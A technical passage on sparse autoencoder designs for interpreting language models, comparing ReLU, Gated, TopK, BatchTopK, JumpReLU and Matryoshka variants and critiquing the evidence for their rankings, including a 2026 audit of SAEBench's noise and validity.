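| ReLU, biases lowered by 0.5 | 2.5, 0.7, 0.5, 0 | 0.4, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 |
| TopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.3, 0, 0 | 2 and 2 |
| BatchTopK, $k = 2$ | 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 3.0, 1.2, 1.0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 3 and 1 |

TopK drops a pre-activation of 1.0 on input A and keeps one of 0.3 on input B. BatchTopK compares pre-activations across both inputs, so it keeps the 1.0 and drops the 0.3. JumpReLU gives the same result with any threshold from 0.3 up to just below 0.9.

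A ReLU SAE can select the same four activations by lowering its biases, but this also subtracts 0.5 from each of them, because a ReLU measures activations from its threshold. In a toy example from the Gated paper, the pre-activation is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 when a feature is absent, and with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 when it is present. A ReLU with its threshold at 0 fires on half of the inputs without the feature. Raising the threshold to 1 reduces this to 16%, but a pre-activation of 2 then gives an activation of 1. Doubling every activation would restore the average but exaggerate the differences, so that 2.5 would become 3. JumpReLU can put its threshold at 1 and leave 2 and 2.5 unchanged.

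### How the rules are related

A Gated encoder with tied weights is a JumpReLU encoder written in another form. Let $z_i$ be the magnitude path's pre-activation for latent $i$. Because the two paths share a direction, the gate's pre-activation is $(z_i - b_{\text{mag},i})\,e^{-r_i} + b_{\text{gate},i}$, and this is positive exactly when

$$z_i > b_{\text{mag},i} - e^{r_i}\, b_{\text{gate},i}$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on the input, so it serves as the JumpReLU threshold $\theta_i$. BatchTopK with its fixed inference threshold is also a JumpReLU encoder, with the same threshold for all latents. Gao and colleagues point out that TopK without an encoder bias acts like a JumpReLU whose threshold changes with each input so that exactly $k$ latents pass.

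ReLU, JumpReLU and TopK also solve versions of one optimisation problem. Given the pre-activations $z$, each returns the non-negative vector $u$ that minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\|u - z\|_2^2 + g(u)$$

for some cost $g$. Mathematicians call the map from $z$ to the best $u$ the proximal operator of $g$. The rules differ only in their cost:

| Cost $g(u)$ | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| none | ReLU |
| $c$ times the sum of the entries | ReLU after subtracting $c$ from every pre-activation |
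| $\theta^2/2$ for each nonzero entry | JumpReLU with threshold $\theta$ |
| none for up to $k$ nonzero entries, infinite for more | TopK |

For JumpReLU, keeping a positive pre-activation $z_i$ adds a penalty of $\theta^2/2$ and dropping it adds $z_i^2/2$, so keeping $z_i$ gives the lower penalty only when it exceeds $\theta$. JumpReLU penalizes each active latent, while TopK limits how many can be active for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch instead. The example above has a limit of four activations across the two inputs, and a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5 happens to keep exactly four.

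Once trained, a weight-tied Gated SAE or a BatchTopK SAE can be rewritten as a JumpReLU SAE that computes the same function. If SAEs of these three designs score differently at the same width, it must be because training led them to different weights. Choosing among these designs therefore largely means choosing a training procedure, which is more like choosing a hyperparameter than the word "architecture" suggests.

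ProLU, an earlier design, supports this view. It has the same activation function as JumpReLU but trains the thresholds with a different approximate gradient. Gao and colleagues found that ProLU reconstructed worse than TopK at a given L0, whereas *Jumping Ahead* reports that JumpReLU does at least as well as TopK. The two comparisons used different language models, which may explain part of the difference.

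### Matryoshka and absorption

Suppose a language model has one feature for animals and another for dogs. An SAE with a latent for each activates both on the word "poodle". If the dog latent's decoder direction also included the animal direction, the SAE could leave the animal latent off for dogs. This would lower L0 without making reconstruction worse, but the animal latent would no longer detect all animals. Any pressure towards sparsity can encourage this kind of absorption, whatever activation rule the SAE uses.

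Bussmann and colleagues introduced a remedy in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). The latents have a fixed order, and the researcher chooses a series of sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n = m$. For each size, the first $m_j$ latents must reconstruct the input by themselves. In the notation used earlier, the reconstructions and the loss are

$$\hat{x}^{(m_j)} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i \le m_j} f_i(x)\, d_i, \qquad \mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \|x - \hat{x}^{(m_j)}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

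If the animal latent is among the first $m_1$ and the dog latent isn't, silencing the animal latent on dogs would make the smallest reconstruction worse, because it can't use the dog latent. This penalty doesn't arise between two latents that always fall in the same group. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) describes the intended result as early latents that encode general features and later ones that specialise.

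The new hyperparameters are the sizes, which the researcher can fix before training or draw at random for each batch. The activation rule still controls sparsity.

The extra terms compete with the full reconstruction. If both were trained to the best possible weights, a Matryoshka SAE could at most match the reconstruction of an SAE with the same activation rule and only the full-size term. The sparsity-fidelity frontier, the best reconstruction a design reaches at each L0, is therefore the wrong measure of its advantage, and its supporters rely on others, such as the absorption score in SAEBench. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) adds that the ordering keeps early latents general but doesn't guarantee that the same useful features reappear across training runs or sparsity levels.

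### Gated SAEs against ReLU SAEs

The papers that introduced the first four new activation rules do rely mainly on the frontier. Their comparisons differ in most other respects:

| New design | Compared with | Language models | Latents per SAE | Sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated | ReLU | GELU-1L, Pythia-2.8B, Gemma-7B | 131,072 against 196,608 (Gemma-7B, most sites) | L0 of about 8 to 212 (Gemma-7B, layer 20) |
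| TopK | ReLU, Gated, ProLU | GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 | 32,768 and 131,072 (GPT-2 Small) | a range of L0; 128 where width varies |
| JumpReLU | Gated, TopK | Gemma 2 9B | about 131,000 | a range including L0 near 20, 75 and 150 |
| BatchTopK | TopK, JumpReLU | GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B | 3,072 to 24,576; 16,384 | L0 of 16, 32 and 64 |

The Gated paper is the most useful of these for judging the size of a gain, because it tabulates its runs. It measures fidelity by replacing the language model's activations with the SAE's reconstructions and recording how much worse the model predicts the next token. The score, loss recovered, is 100% if the prediction loss doesn't change and 0% if the loss is as bad as when zeros replace the activations. Because Gated SAEs need more compute per step, the paper gave the ReLU SAEs 50% more latents.

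These runs come from the residual stream, the running total of activations that a language model's layers read and add to, at layer 20 of Gemma-7B:

| Design | L0 | Loss recovered | Increase in prediction loss | Latents still alive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.0 | 94.48% | 0.94 | 99% |
| Gated | 15.6 | 97.70% | 0.39 | 98% |
| ReLU | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.49 | 88% |
| Gated | 28.0 | 98.53% | 0.25 | 99% |
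| ReLU | 46.4 | 97.95% | 0.35 | 100% |

At equal L0, the Gated SAEs did about half as much damage to the language model's predictions as the ReLU SAEs, or less. With 15.6 active latents, a Gated SAE did nearly as well as a ReLU SAE with 46.4. The paper's summary is that Gated SAEs typically need half as many active latents for comparable fidelity. On Pythia-2.8B they were better at every site tested, and on Gemma-7B they were better at all but one of the residual-stream and MLP sites (an MLP is one of the two main parts of a layer, along with attention).

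The paper doesn't report how many seeds it used, but its tables list some settings more than once. Three Gated runs at layer 20 have the same penalty, learning rate and width. Their L0 ranges from 28.0 to 29.3, and their increase in prediction loss ranges from 0.235 to 0.251. The gap in loss between ReLU and Gated at this L0 is about 15 times as large as the range in loss across the three runs. The paper doesn't explain what differed between these runs, so they are only a rough guide to the effect of a seed.

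Runs that repeat other settings agree less well. Two Gated runs at layer 13 share the same settings, yet one has an L0 of 146 and increases the loss by 0.04, while the other has an L0 of 97 and increases it by 0.10. In both, about a third of the latents were dead. Two other runs at the same layer, with double the penalty and almost no dead latents, gave nearly identical results (L0 of 62.6 and 63.7, loss recovered of 99.76% and 99.77%).

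Dead latents also distort the comparison between designs. At layer 27 in the residual stream, the best ReLU SAE recovered 62% of the loss and the best Gated SAE recovered 90%, a much larger gap than at layer 20. But only about 6,000 of that ReLU SAE's latents (3%) were alive, compared with about 44,000 in the Gated SAE. The ReLU SAEs were given 50% more latents, but this did not compensate when most of them died. Layer 20 is a fairer test because most latents survived in both designs.

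Rajamanoharan and colleagues also tested whether the gain comes only from undoing shrinkage. They froze a trained ReLU SAE and learned a new scale and shift for each latent's magnitude. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the gap. In a similar test, Gao and colleagues kept the set of active latents from a trained ReLU SAE and found the best activation values for them. This closed only part of the gap to TopK. So the newer designs must also choose better latents for each input, learn better dictionaries, or both.

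To compare the dictionaries on their own, the Gated team discarded the encoders and chose the activations with a search algorithm. Gated dictionaries reconstructed slightly better at most sparsity levels, but the best ReLU dictionary was comparable to the best Gated one. By this measure, the choice of design affects the dictionary much less than the frontier suggests, and much of the improvement lies in the encoder. The test covers only reconstruction, and the team did not examine which features the designs learn, leaving that to future work.

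Human raters found no clear difference either. They scored the interpretability of 150 latents from Pythia-2.8B and 192 from Gemma-7B as 0, 1 or 2, without knowing which design each latent came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26.

### Comparisons among the newer designs

Gao and colleagues compared TopK with ReLU, Gated and ProLU at layer 8 of GPT-2 Small. At 32,768 latents, TopK reconstructed activations better than ReLU or ProLU at the same L0 and about as well as Gated. At 131,072 latents, they also measured the effect on the language model's predictions, and TopK did better than all three on that measure. At an L0 of 128, its advantage over ReLU grew with width. They repeated some of the comparisons on GPT-4 and got consistent results, though they were less confident in them.

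*Jumping Ahead* compared SAEs trained on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs were consistently more faithful than Gated SAEs, and as good as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. The paper has no ReLU baseline and calls JumpReLU "a mild improvement" over existing methods. JumpReLU SAEs are also more efficient to train, because they need no auxiliary loss and don't have to sort activations.

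In the same experiments, the TopK and JumpReLU SAEs with L0 near 70 had a small group of latents that fired on more than 10% of tokens, and the Gated SAEs did not. These latents made up less than 0.06% of the total, or fewer than 80 in each SAE, and tended to be less interpretable. In a footnote, Rajamanoharan and colleagues speculate that Gated SAEs may already be close to the best trade-off between sparsity and fidelity possible without such latents. If so, some of JumpReLU's advantage in fidelity comes from these less interpretable latents. Five human raters found randomly chosen latents from the three designs about equally interpretable, in 405 ratings covering 81 SAEs.

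Bussmann and colleagues found that BatchTopK reconstructed better than TopK on both GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B. On GPT-2 Small, it also beat JumpReLU at all three sparsity levels, in both reconstruction error and effect on the language model's predictions. On Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK had lower reconstruction error than JumpReLU at every level, but JumpReLU did less damage to predictions at an L0 of 32 and 64. Bussmann and colleagues call BatchTopK comparable to JumpReLU in the abstract, but claim in the introduction that it consistently reconstructs better.

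The TopK, JumpReLU and BatchTopK papers present their gains as plotted curves, so "slightly better" is hard to quantify. All three designs set small activations to zero, which a plain ReLU SAE can't do without shrinking the rest. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU SAE with a weak penalty and applying TopK or JumpReLU afterwards sometimes works better than training it with a stronger penalty. The Gated paper also acknowledges that pruning weak activations from ReLU SAEs might close some of the gap. None of the main comparisons prunes the ReLU baseline in this way, although doing so takes little compute.

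### Tuning, measures and dead latents

Inventors of a method usually tune it more carefully than its rivals, and these comparisons show signs of that. *Jumping Ahead* found in a preliminary study that less momentum in the optimiser slightly improved JumpReLU SAEs, and then trained every design without momentum and at the same learning rate of $7 \times 10^{-5}$. Bussmann and colleagues trained their JumpReLU baseline with momentum, at more than four times that learning rate and on 1 billion tokens instead of 8 billion. They adjusted its penalty to match the target L0 but report no search over its learning rate. The best settings may well differ between language models, but if a JumpReLU SAE does worse under these conditions, the other design isn't necessarily better.

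Tuning doesn't always favour the new method. Rajamanoharan and colleagues chose the learning rate for their Gated SAEs from a search on ReLU SAEs. Gao and colleagues tried four learning rates for their ReLU baseline and three for their Gated baseline, testing each rate with five penalty strengths.

Bussmann and colleagues also criticise *Jumping Ahead* for comparing SAEs with noticeably different L0, because it picked whichever SAE came closest to a target L0. This objection applies to the interpretability ratings. It applies less to the fidelity results, which come from comparing whole curves over a range of L0.

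The comparisons also differ in how they match width. The Gated paper gave ReLU SAEs more latents to roughly equalise compute, while the later papers gave every design the same number. At equal width, a Gated SAE has the advantage of using more compute per training step. Both rules are defensible, but a researcher limited by compute and one limited by the number of latents to inspect could reach different conclusions from the same runs.

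The choice of fidelity measure can also change the ranking, as it did for BatchTopK and JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B. Loss recovered is particularly hard to interpret because its zero point depends on how much the language model's loss rises when zeros replace its activations. In the residual stream of Gemma-7B, the same increase of 0.4 in prediction loss would score 98.6% at layer 13 and 96.0% at layer 27. One ReLU SAE on the attention output at layer 27 scored 121% with practically no active latents (an L0 of 0.0), because replacing the activations with a constant happened to improve the model's predictions on that data set.

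Gao and colleagues argue that loss recovered makes reconstructions look too good. When they substituted the reconstructions of their largest SAE into GPT-4, loss recovered was 98.2%, but the resulting prediction loss was what they would expect from a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. *Jumping Ahead* instead reports the increase in prediction loss, which avoids the arbitrary zero point used in loss recovered.

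The findings on dead latents conflict. In the Gated paper, most latents died in many of the ReLU SAEs on Gemma-7B, with little apparent pattern in which runs were affected. Gao and colleagues found few dead latents in their ReLU, Gated and ProLU baselines, with counts similar to or lower than those in their TopK SAEs. *Jumping Ahead* found that about 40% of latents were dead in Gated SAEs trained with the original Gated loss at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, but avoided the problem with a modified penalty. The last two papers both count a latent as dead if it doesn't activate for around 10 million tokens, so different definitions don't explain their disagreement.

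The rest of the training recipe is a more likely explanation. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die in TopK SAEs trained without countermeasures. Most of the reduction in dead latents came from the auxiliary loss and from starting each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. The same activation rule can therefore leave most latents dead or nearly all of them alive. If a comparison applies such measures to only one design, the difference it finds may be partly due to the measures.

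None of the four papers describes repeating its comparison of designs over several seeds. This matters least for the newer designs' advantage over ReLU, which is large on Gemma-7B and was also found by OpenAI's team on GPT-2 Small. The ranking among the newer designs is much less certain. JumpReLU is level with TopK or slightly ahead on one model, BatchTopK is ahead of JumpReLU on another, and on a third the winner depends on the measure. Differences this small could easily come from the choice of learning rate or a lucky run, and only repeated training with each design properly tuned could rule that out. The Gated, JumpReLU and BatchTopK papers also share an author, Neel Nanda, so they aren't fully independent.

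## The 2026 audit of SAEBench

Researchers compare newer SAE designs largely by their SAEBench scores. In a May 2026 audit, Chanin tested how far they can trust these scores. He co-authored the benchmark with Karvonen and colleagues.

The audit covers the six evaluations that aim to measure general quality:

| Evaluation | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Sparse probing (default) | whether a few latents can predict a labelled concept, on 5 data sets |
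| sae-probes | the same, on 113 data sets and with more careful fitting |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether switching off some latents removes a misleading cue, such as gender, from a classifier of professions |
| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether switching off some latents damages the classifier for one concept but spares those for related concepts |
| Automated interpretability | whether a language model can predict from a written description when a latent will fire |
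| RAVEL | whether editing latents changes one attribute of an entity, such as a city's country, and leaves the others alone |

The audit leaves out feature absorption and a measure of how latents are structured because each diagnoses one particular fault. It also leaves out unlearning because that test needs chat models. Most evaluations give several scores, one for each number of latents used. For example, TPP top-50 is the TPP score with 50 latents switched off.

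### Scoring one SAE five times

To measure the noise in the benchmark, Chanin ran every evaluation on one trained SAE with five evaluation seeds. The SAE was a JumpReLU SAE from Gemma Scope with about 65,000 latents, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Because the SAE never changed, any spread in a score must come from the evaluation, for instance from the texts or latents it samples.

Suppose a researcher scores two SAEs once each and wants to know whether the gap between them is real. If repeated evaluations of one SAE have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two single scores has a variance of $2\sigma^2$. With $\sigma$ known, chance alone would produce a gap larger than $1.96\sqrt{2}\,\sigma \approx 2.77\sigma$ only 5% of the time. The audit has just an estimate $s$ from five runs, so it replaces 1.96 with 2.776, the equivalent value from a t-distribution with four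 degrees of freedom:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.776 \times \sqrt{2} \times s \approx 3.93\,s$$

This gives the following minimum reliable differences:

| Measure | Mean score | Standard deviation | Minimum reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Default sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
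| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| SCR top-10 | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| Default sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| TPP top-50 | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |
| SCR top-500 | 0.351 | 0.022 | 0.086 |

On TPP top-50, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as another for a single comparison to be meaningful. On one-latent probing, using 113 data sets instead of 5 reduces the threshold for a meaningful difference by a factor of almost nine. RAVEL disentangle has low noise because of how it is calculated. In the audit's tables, it equals the average of RAVEL's other two scores, each of which has a standard deviation of about 0.02, so their errors must nearly cancel.

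The thresholds are approximate because each standard deviation is estimated from five runs, and the true value could plausibly be from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. The noise also depends on the SAE. Chanin repeated the test on three more SAEs and says the noise differs between them by up to about a factor of two, but in his tables it differs by more for some scores. The standard deviation of SCR top-500 is 0.007 on an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.060 on one for GPT-2 Small. For TPP top-50 it ranges from 0.003 to 0.025. Anyone who relies on these two measures would need to work out the threshold for their own SAE.

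Averaging over several evaluations reduces the noise. With $S$ evaluations of each SAE, the audit gives the threshold as $t \times s\sqrt{2/S}$, where $t$ comes from a t-distribution with $2S-2$ degrees of freedom. It reports thresholds of roughly $1.6s$ for three evaluations and $1.0s$ for five. Both are too low, since the formula gives about $2.3s$ and $1.5s$.

A gap above the threshold shows that two particular SAEs differ, but the difference may not come from their designs, because retraining either SAE from another seed might change its score by more than the gap.

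Changing the evaluation seed also leaves the other evaluation settings fixed, and those settings strongly affect automated interpretability scores. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) compared three SAE designs (BatchTopK, Matryoshka and standard) on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The study varied the text corpus, the random draw of example texts, the language model that writes the descriptions and the wording of those descriptions. On Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in one interpretability score and the design for less than 7%. The design's largest share on any score was 11%, on Apertus-8B, where the corpus accounted for 50%.

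Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that evaluation choices outweigh architecture on all four scores they tested. Like the 2019 study, they add up several sources of variance and compare the total with a single source. They also use the scores of individual latents, which are far noisier than the averages that SAEBench reports. On Pythia-160M, the average of one score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four corpora, although the ranking of individual latents changed substantially. The stable average is consistent with the standard deviation of 0.004 in the audit, where each score is an average over 1,000 latents. The study therefore gives more reason for caution when picking out the most interpretable latents than when comparing averages from a single fixed pipeline. Van der Ben and colleagues did not repeat training with different seeds, so their study can't compare the effect of architecture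 with that of seed.

### Two designs at two sparsity levels

Chanin next tested whether the scores can be used to distinguish different SAEs. He trained four SAEs on the same layer of Gemma-2-2B: a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE at each of $k = 50$ and $k = 100$. Each had 32,768 latents and was trained on 1.5 billion tokens with the same training seed. He saved 28 snapshots of each SAE during training and scored all except the first, which was untrained.

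For each measure, he calculated a signal-to-noise ratio. The signal is the standard deviation of the four SAEs' average scores after the first 100 million tokens. The noise is the standard deviation of each SAE's scores around its own smooth trend during training. A ratio of 1 means that the four SAEs differ from one another about as much as a single SAE fluctuates between snapshots.

| Measure | Signal-to-noise ratio |
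|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 14.2 |
| sae-probes | 5.4 to 6.6 |
| Default sparse probing, one latent | 4.2 |
| Default sparse probing, ten latents | 2.8 |
| SCR, 2 to 20 latents | 3.5 to 3.9 |
| RAVEL disentangle | 2.6 |
| Automated interpretability | 1.8 |
| SCR, 50 or more latents | 1.5 |
| TPP, 5, 10 or 500 latents | 1.1 to 1.6 |

Chanin says that picking a winner from one snapshot is roughly a coin flip for measures with a ratio of 2 or less. That is too pessimistic for automated interpretability, which has a ratio of 1.8. If scores are normally distributed, a single snapshot at that ratio would put two randomly chosen SAEs in the right order about 84% of the time. Picking the best of four is harder, but a single snapshot would still do much better than guessing.

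These ratios combine the effects of architecture and sparsity, because the four SAEs differ in both. An SAE with 100 active latents should reconstruct better than one with 50, whatever its architecture, so much of the 14.2 for reconstruction error may reflect the difference in $k$. The audit could have used the same panel to estimate the two effects separately, by averaging over sparsity levels to isolate architecture and over architectures to isolate sparsity, but it doesn't report these estimates.

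### Four Matryoshka variants with three seeds

The other panel has repeated seeds. All of its SAEs are Matryoshka SAEs with 32,768 latents and $k = 100$, trained for 300 million tokens. They differ in $n$, the number of smaller sizes at which the SAE must also reconstruct the input. The training procedure draws these $n$ sizes at random for every batch, between 64 and 32,768. The panel has three training seeds for each $n$ from 1 to 4, for a total of 12 training runs.

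This is a small change, because all four variants cover the same range of sizes over training, and $n$ mainly determines how many of those sizes each batch includes. Researchers often have to choose between variants this similar, but the panel can't show how much a larger change, such as a different sparsity level, would matter.

Chanin scored nine snapshots of each run, from 60 million tokens onwards, which gives 108 scores per measure. Let $x_{v,s,t}$ be the score of variant $v$ with seed $s$ at snapshot $t$. In these terms, the three variances he compares are:

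$$V_{\text{variant}} = \mathrm{Var}_v\big(\mathrm{mean}_{s,t}\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

$$V_{\text{seed}} = \mathrm{mean}_v\big(\mathrm{Var}_s(\mathrm{mean}_t\, x_{v,s,t})\big)$$

$$V_{\text{snapshot}} = \mathrm{mean}_{v,s}\big(\mathrm{Var}_t\, x_{v,s,t}\big)$$

The table gives each as a share of their total. The last column leaves out the snapshot share and gives the variant's share of what remains. For one-latent sae-probes, that is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.08), or 77%.

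| Measure | Variant | Seed | Snapshot | Variant's part without snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.61 | about 100% |
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 77% |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 74% |
| RAVEL disentangle | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.49 | 49% |
| Automated interpretability | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 59% |
| TPP top-10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.77 | 43% |
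| SCR top-10 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.46 | 17% |
| Default sparse probing, five latents | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.26 | 12% |
| Default sparse probing, one latent | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.24 | 7% |

In the sae-probes version of one-latent probing, the variant matters about three times as much as the seed, but in the default version, the seed matters about fourteen times as much as the variant. Both versions test the same 12 SAEs, so which matters more here depends on the data sets in the benchmark.

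Leaving out the snapshots makes sense because researchers usually compare finished SAEs. The snapshot variance also includes real improvement during training, which makes the other two shares look too small. But the seed variance is based on averages over nine snapshots, so a score from one finished SAE would be noisier.

The audit treats a variant share above 0.20 as reliable evidence that a score distinguishes the variants, because simulated noise exceeded that level in fewer than one trial in a thousand. Only seven of the 34 scores pass: sae-probes with one latent and with five, RAVEL disentangle, and four that the audit calls core reconstruction metrics. One of these four is actually the fraction of latents still alive, and it has the largest variant share of any score, at 0.78. Another twelve scores fall between 0.10 and 0.20, which the audit counts as weak evidence.

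This bar is too lenient for measures that depend heavily on the seed. The simulation treats all 108 scores as independent, but a run's seed affects all nine of its snapshots. Even if the four variants were identical, their averages over three seeds would still differ, with a variance of about a third of the seed variance. The variant's part in the last column would then be about 25% on average, and by a standard F-test it would exceed 58% in about one panel in twenty. Both sae-probes scores are well above 58%. Automated interpretability is barely above it, and RAVEL disentangle is below it even though it passes the audit's bar. SCR top-20 has a variant share of 0.15, so the audit counts it as weak evidence. But its seed share is 0.68, so the variant's part is only 18%, less than the 25% that identical variants would produce on average.

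The best variant also depended on the seed. On nine of the 34 scores, including default one-latent probing, SCR top-10 and TPP top-10, each seed had a different best variant. Chanin points out that this is no more than chance would produce, since three random choices among four variants are all different 38% of the time. But the reconstruction measures ranked the variants in the same order with every seed, from $n = 1$ (best) to $n = 4$ (worst), as expected if each extra size competes with the full reconstruction. On five-latent sae-probes, $n = 2$ was consistently best, so the measures that repeat well don't all rank the same variant first.

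### Architecture against seed

Neither panel compares the effect of architecture with the effect of seed, because the panel with several seeds varies one setting within one architecture, and the panel with two architectures has only one seed. A researcher can't combine the two panels' shares either, because the panels differ in training length and in the Matryoshka procedure.

The closest counterpart in the 2019 study is therefore the strength of an objective, not the choice among objectives. Strength explained 22% of the variance and the seed 41%, so strength accounted for 35% of their combined share. That is between the 7% for default one-latent probing and the 77% for sae-probes, but the comparison is rough. The 2019 study tried six widely spaced strengths, while this panel has four similar values of $n$, which lowers the share due to $n$. The 2019 study also had 50 seeds instead of three,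 used seven data sets instead of one layer of one language model, and scored only finished models. Chanin warns that three seeds are the minimum for this kind of analysis and that the individual shares are imprecise.

For default one-latent probing, we can use the two panels to guess how differences between seeds compare with larger differences between SAEs. On the Matryoshka panel, the seed variance was about three times the snapshot variance, so the standard deviation was about 1.7 times as large across seeds as across snapshots. If the same held for the cross-architecture panel, its signal-to-noise ratio would fall from 4.2 against snapshots to about 2.4 against seeds. The real figure is probably lower, because the snapshot variance on the Matryoshka panel includes improvement during training, which the signal-to-noise ratio removes. Even so, the four SAEs might well differ by more than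 seeds do on this measure, though an unknown part of that difference would come from sparsity rather than architecture.

Chanin didn't repeat seeds on the cross-architecture panel because each of its SAEs took about 12 hours to train on an H100 graphics processor. He argues that these SAEs differ enough for one seed to be broadly sufficient, though he considers a repeat with several seeds useful future work. His argument is plausible for reconstruction error and sae-probes, where the seed made little difference on the other panel, but less convincing for default sparse probing and SCR, where it made a large difference. A shorter experiment could settle the matter, since an SAE trained for 300 million tokens took about three hours. Training two designs at two sparsity levels with three seeds would take about 36 hours, as long as the Matryoshka panel took.

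### Which scores track known features

A repeatable score can still measure the wrong thing. To check for this, Chanin trained 35 SAEs, covering five designs at seven sparsity levels, on synthetic activations whose true features he knew. He built imitations of the SAEBench tests for this data and compared each score with the mean correlation coefficient (MCC) between the SAE's dictionary and the true features. He couldn't test automated interpretability or RAVEL this way because both require real text.

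The table gives rank correlations with MCC for features that SAEs of this size should be able to learn. Probing used 1, 4 or 16 latents, and SCR and TPP were measured with 10, 100 or 500 latents switched off.

| Test | Fewest latents | Middle | Most latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing for single features | 0.70 | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Probing for combinations of features | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.87 |
| TPP | −0.03 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
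| SCR | 0.65 | −0.15 | −0.64 |

Probing tracks the true features reasonably well throughout. The dip to 0.49 probably occurs because the task becomes too easy. With 16 latents, the trained SAEs' MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79, but almost all of them identified single features with over 99% accuracy, so the task can't rank good SAEs.

Some of these correlations may reflect sparsity instead of quality. In this panel, MCC tended to rise or level off as L0 increased, so any score that also rises with L0 would correlate with MCC. The audit doesn't give correlations at a fixed L0, which would show whether probing scores are higher for the better of two equally sparse designs.

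Another check used a real SAE, from Gemma Scope, with its decoder directions shuffled among the latents. Each latent still fired on the same inputs but pointed in the wrong direction, so the SAE could no longer reconstruct anything. Its sae-probes score stayed at 0.881, its automated interpretability score stayed at 0.790, and its default probing score moved only from 0.858 to 0.857, because these three evaluations depend only on when latents fire. The damage did show up in TPP, SCR and RAVEL. RAVEL disentangle fell from 0.697 to 0.290, and SCR top-10 fell from 0.208 to about zero.

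The most reliable measure in the audit, sae-probes, therefore does not evaluate the decoder directions that make up an SAE's dictionary. An SAE design that learned better decoder directions but detected concepts equally well would score no higher. This matters when connecting scores with learned features, because researchers usually match features by decoder direction.

### The advice against SCR and TPP

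Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Removal Tasks* introduced TPP and an automated test related to SCR because the field lacked good performance measures and relied on indirect ones.

One of his arguments is that both scores can fall as training continues. On the cross-architecture panel, TPP rose during training for all four SAEs when 10 or fewer latents were switched off, and fell for all four when 50 or more were. SCR top-10, a standard setting, fell by 0.065 per billion tokens for the BatchTopK SAE with $k = 50$ and by 0.033 for the one with $k = 100$. If these scores measured quality, the drops would mean that longer training made the SAEs worse.

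That is possible, because training rewards accurate reconstruction, and an SAE that reconstructs better might spread a concept over more latents, making the concept harder to remove. The synthetic results are stronger evidence because the true features are known. TPP top-10 had almost no correlation with MCC for the features that the SAEs should have learned, but a correlation of 0.42 for rarer features that they weren't expected to learn. When SCR switched off 50 or more latents, SAEs that recovered the true features better got lower scores. Even at the standard setting of 10, an ideal SAE built from the true features scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

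SCR also depends on details unrelated to the SAE. When Chanin raised the batch size used to train its classifiers from 16 to 64, its correlation with MCC dropped from 0.79 to 0.54. Those two figures include the ideal SAE and three deliberately damaged ones. In further tests on altered versions of the synthetic data, the correlation for SCR top-10 ranged from 0.90 down to −0.10. Each correlation in these further tests comes from only five trained SAEs, and a rank correlation over five items can vary widely by chance, though Chanin treats the result as a serious failure.

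The case against TPP is strong because at every setting it is noisy, unrelated to the truth or falling during training. The case against SCR top-10 is less clear. Its correlation with MCC is 0.65, close to the 0.70 for one-latent probing, and its signal-to-noise ratio is higher than RAVEL's. TPP and SCR are also two of the three audited evaluations that detected the shuffled decoder. Dropping both would leave RAVEL, which Chanin could run only on the Gemma SAEs, and the basic reconstruction measures to detect such a fault.

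### What the audit means for SAEBench's rankings

Karvonen and colleagues report that, at L0 between 20 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs do best on TPP, SCR, RAVEL and feature absorption, and close to best on sparse probing. If we follow the audit's advice, we should discount the TPP and SCR results. The audit didn't test the absorption metric, so its reliability is unknown. That leaves RAVEL, but the seed affected its disentangle score as much as the SAE variant did. The Matryoshka design may still be better, but the evidence for it is weaker than a lead on four measures suggests.

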